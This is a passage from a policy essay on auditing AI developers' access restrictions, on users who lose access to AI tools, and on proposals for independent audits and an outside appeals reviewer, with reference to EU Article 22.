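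OpenAI took a step in this direction in November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. This is more than most companies allow, but OpenAI chose the assessors. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on the development and deployment of such models can be independently audited. For a cyber screen, an auditor would be more convincing if a regulator appointed it and the company couldn't end the contract after a bad result. If customers store the records, the auditor would also need each customer's permission to look at the sessions behind an alert.

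Audits improve the system on average but do little for an individual it has shut out. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw verified access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI does better by offering to consider content the customer submits, but it is still reviewing its own decision. The government's exclusion of foreign users in June was even harder to challenge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials had not made the order public. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers, but most users could only wait.

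European law may protect some individuals better. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Where such decisions are allowed, it generally gives that person a right to have a human reconsider them. Losing access to a coding agent might count as a significant effect for someone who earns a living with it, but a company that loses its account has no such right.

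An outside reviewer could handle the hardest cases, in which the developer can't show a user the evidence because it comes from other people's sessions. The reviewer would read that evidence under a duty of confidentiality, hear the user's explanation and be able to restore access. To keep the cost down, developers could limit these appeals to long suspensions and refusals of verified access, and let the user continue with a weaker model during the appeal. If the government contributed to the decision, as it may with Anthropic's highest tier, the reviewer would need to see the government's reasons too.
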